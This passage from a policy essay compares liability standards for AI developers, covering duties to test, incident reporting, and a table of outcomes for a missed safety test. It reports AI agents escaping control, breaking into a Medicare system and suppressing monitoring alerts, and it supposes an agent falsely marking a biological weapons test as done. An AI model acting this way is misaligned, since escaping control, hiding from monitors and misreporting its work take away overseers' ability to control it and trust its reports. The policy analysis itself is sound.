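OpenAI will find any new escape much harder to excuse. According to an NBC report summarised in SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, the company has now told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents, though it had made only 27 public. If the same weakness causes another break-in, California will be able to argue that OpenAI knew about the weakness and carried on.

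Developers can make this evidence harder to obtain. In the United States, a company can often keep its confidential requests for legal advice out of court, so it has a reason to run its most sensitive incident reviews through its lawyers. Telling a lawyer the underlying facts does not protect those facts from disclosure, but a regulator may have to reconstruct them from raw logs instead of reading a summary.

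### Why a knowledge rule can reward not testing

All of this evidence exists because somebody tested a model, wrote a warning or looked for past incidents. If the law punishes companies only for what they knew, the easiest way to comply may be to find out less.

Suppose a safety test costs €2 million and has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw. Finding one would force the developer to delay the launch by two weeks, which would cost €77 million on the assumptions used earlier for an early release. Testing therefore costs an average of €9.7 million, including €7.7 million for the delay. A developer that doesn't test cannot know about the flaw, so it pays nothing under a pure knowledge rule.

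Now suppose the law uses a negligence standard, and a hidden flaw has a 50% chance of causing harm that leads to a fine. An untested model then has a 5% chance of leading to a fine, so testing would be cheaper for the developer if the fine were above €194 million. The law could instead punish the failure to test, whether or not the model had a flaw. If the regulator noticed one missing test in four, a fine of about €39 million would be enough, because the chance of a fine would rise from 5% to 25%.

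Developers do have other reasons to test. A dangerous flaw can drive away customers, and engineers need to know how their models behave. OpenAI searched billions of past runs and found the Medicare break-in, which the Australian government had not noticed. But a few months later, California cited the company's own count of 80 incidents against it. A rival that had never searched its records would have had no incidents to report. Regulators should be careful about ranking developers by the number of incidents they report, because the company that searched most thoroughly may report the most.

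The most direct remedy is a duty to test. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. A company can still meet this duty with a weak test, so a regulator or an independent evaluator needs some say in what counts. Australia is considering requiring developers to allow independent assessments and keep safety controls in place at every stage of development, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Controls at every stage matter here because both break-ins happened during testing, too early for a test of the finished model to prevent them.

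A negligence standard weakens the incentive to avoid looking for risks, because it covers what a company should have known as well as what it knew. But a developer that found a small risk, judged it acceptable and released the model may still look worse in court than one that never checked, because its lawyers have to explain the record of that decision. American courts address a similar problem with repairs. If a shop fixes a broken step after a customer falls, the customer usually can't use the repair to prove negligence, because shops might otherwise leave steps broken.

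Texas protects testing more directly. Under TRAIGA, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including adversarial testing, which gives it a good reason to look for violations. The defence would be safer if it clearly required the company to fix the problem promptly, because a company that finds a violation and doesn't fix it deserves less protection than one that never found it.

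Lawmakers can also protect companies that report incidents quickly. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report break-ins by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was voluntary. Australia is expected to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. American pilots already have similar protection. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it to a confidential NASA system within ten days, even if the FAA later finds a violation. The protection does not cover deliberate breaches.

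The reporting deadline needs a sensible starting point. If OpenAI had had 72 hours from the day its security team recorded the Medicare incident, its email would have been nearly four weeks late. But that deadline would have left out the eight weeks in which the company hadn't noticed the break-in, and it would give developers another reason not to look for incidents. New York's legislature partly dealt with this in the original RAISE Act, which started the deadline when a developer learned facts that gave it a reasonable belief that an incident had happened. A duty to monitor agents while they run would address the remaining problem, which is that a developer that doesn't look may never learn those facts.

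The law also has to cover the right incidents. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", but its definition of loss of control requires death or bodily injury, so the Medicare break-in would probably not have qualified. The law should specify whom developers must notify, too. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days later.

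### The missed test under each standard

The three versions of the missed test come out very differently depending on the standard:

| What the regulator has to prove | Test forgotten | Test skipped to save two weeks | Test skipped and concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the breach, as with SB 53's duty to follow a framework | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Negligence, as under the EU AI Act | Probably liable | Liable | Liable |
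| Knowledge that the test had not run | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
| Intent to deceive | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| Intent to encourage harm or crime, as in Texas | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |

A knowledge standard penalizes a developer when a manager knowingly skips a required test, but not when staff forget to run it. That distinction seems fair, but it also gives the developer a reason to keep its release process vague, so that nobody can be sure who knew what. A negligence standard covers both cases and removes the advantage of vagueness. The regulator can still impose a larger fine when a manager knew the test was being skipped.

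Under California's rule on false statements, the company that forgot the test would also need reasonable grounds for announcing that it had followed its framework in full. If the manager who skipped the test had approved that announcement, the good-faith exception would not protect the company, because he knew the announcement was false. In the third version, he had the documentation altered, and no exception applies.

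An AI agent could also cause the breach in this example. Suppose the developer uses an agent to manage its release checklist, and the agent marks the biological weapons test as complete although the test never ran. The manager reads the checklist and approves the release. No employee knew that the test was missing, so the developer would not be liable under a knowledge standard. The American rule on employees' crimes would not change this, because the agent is not an employee. Under strict liability, the developer would still be liable unless it could plead reasonable mistake.

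Under a negligence standard, the answer would depend on whether a careful developer would let an agent confirm a safety test without a person checking the logs. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A developer that had read that report would struggle to justify relying on the agent's confirmation alone.
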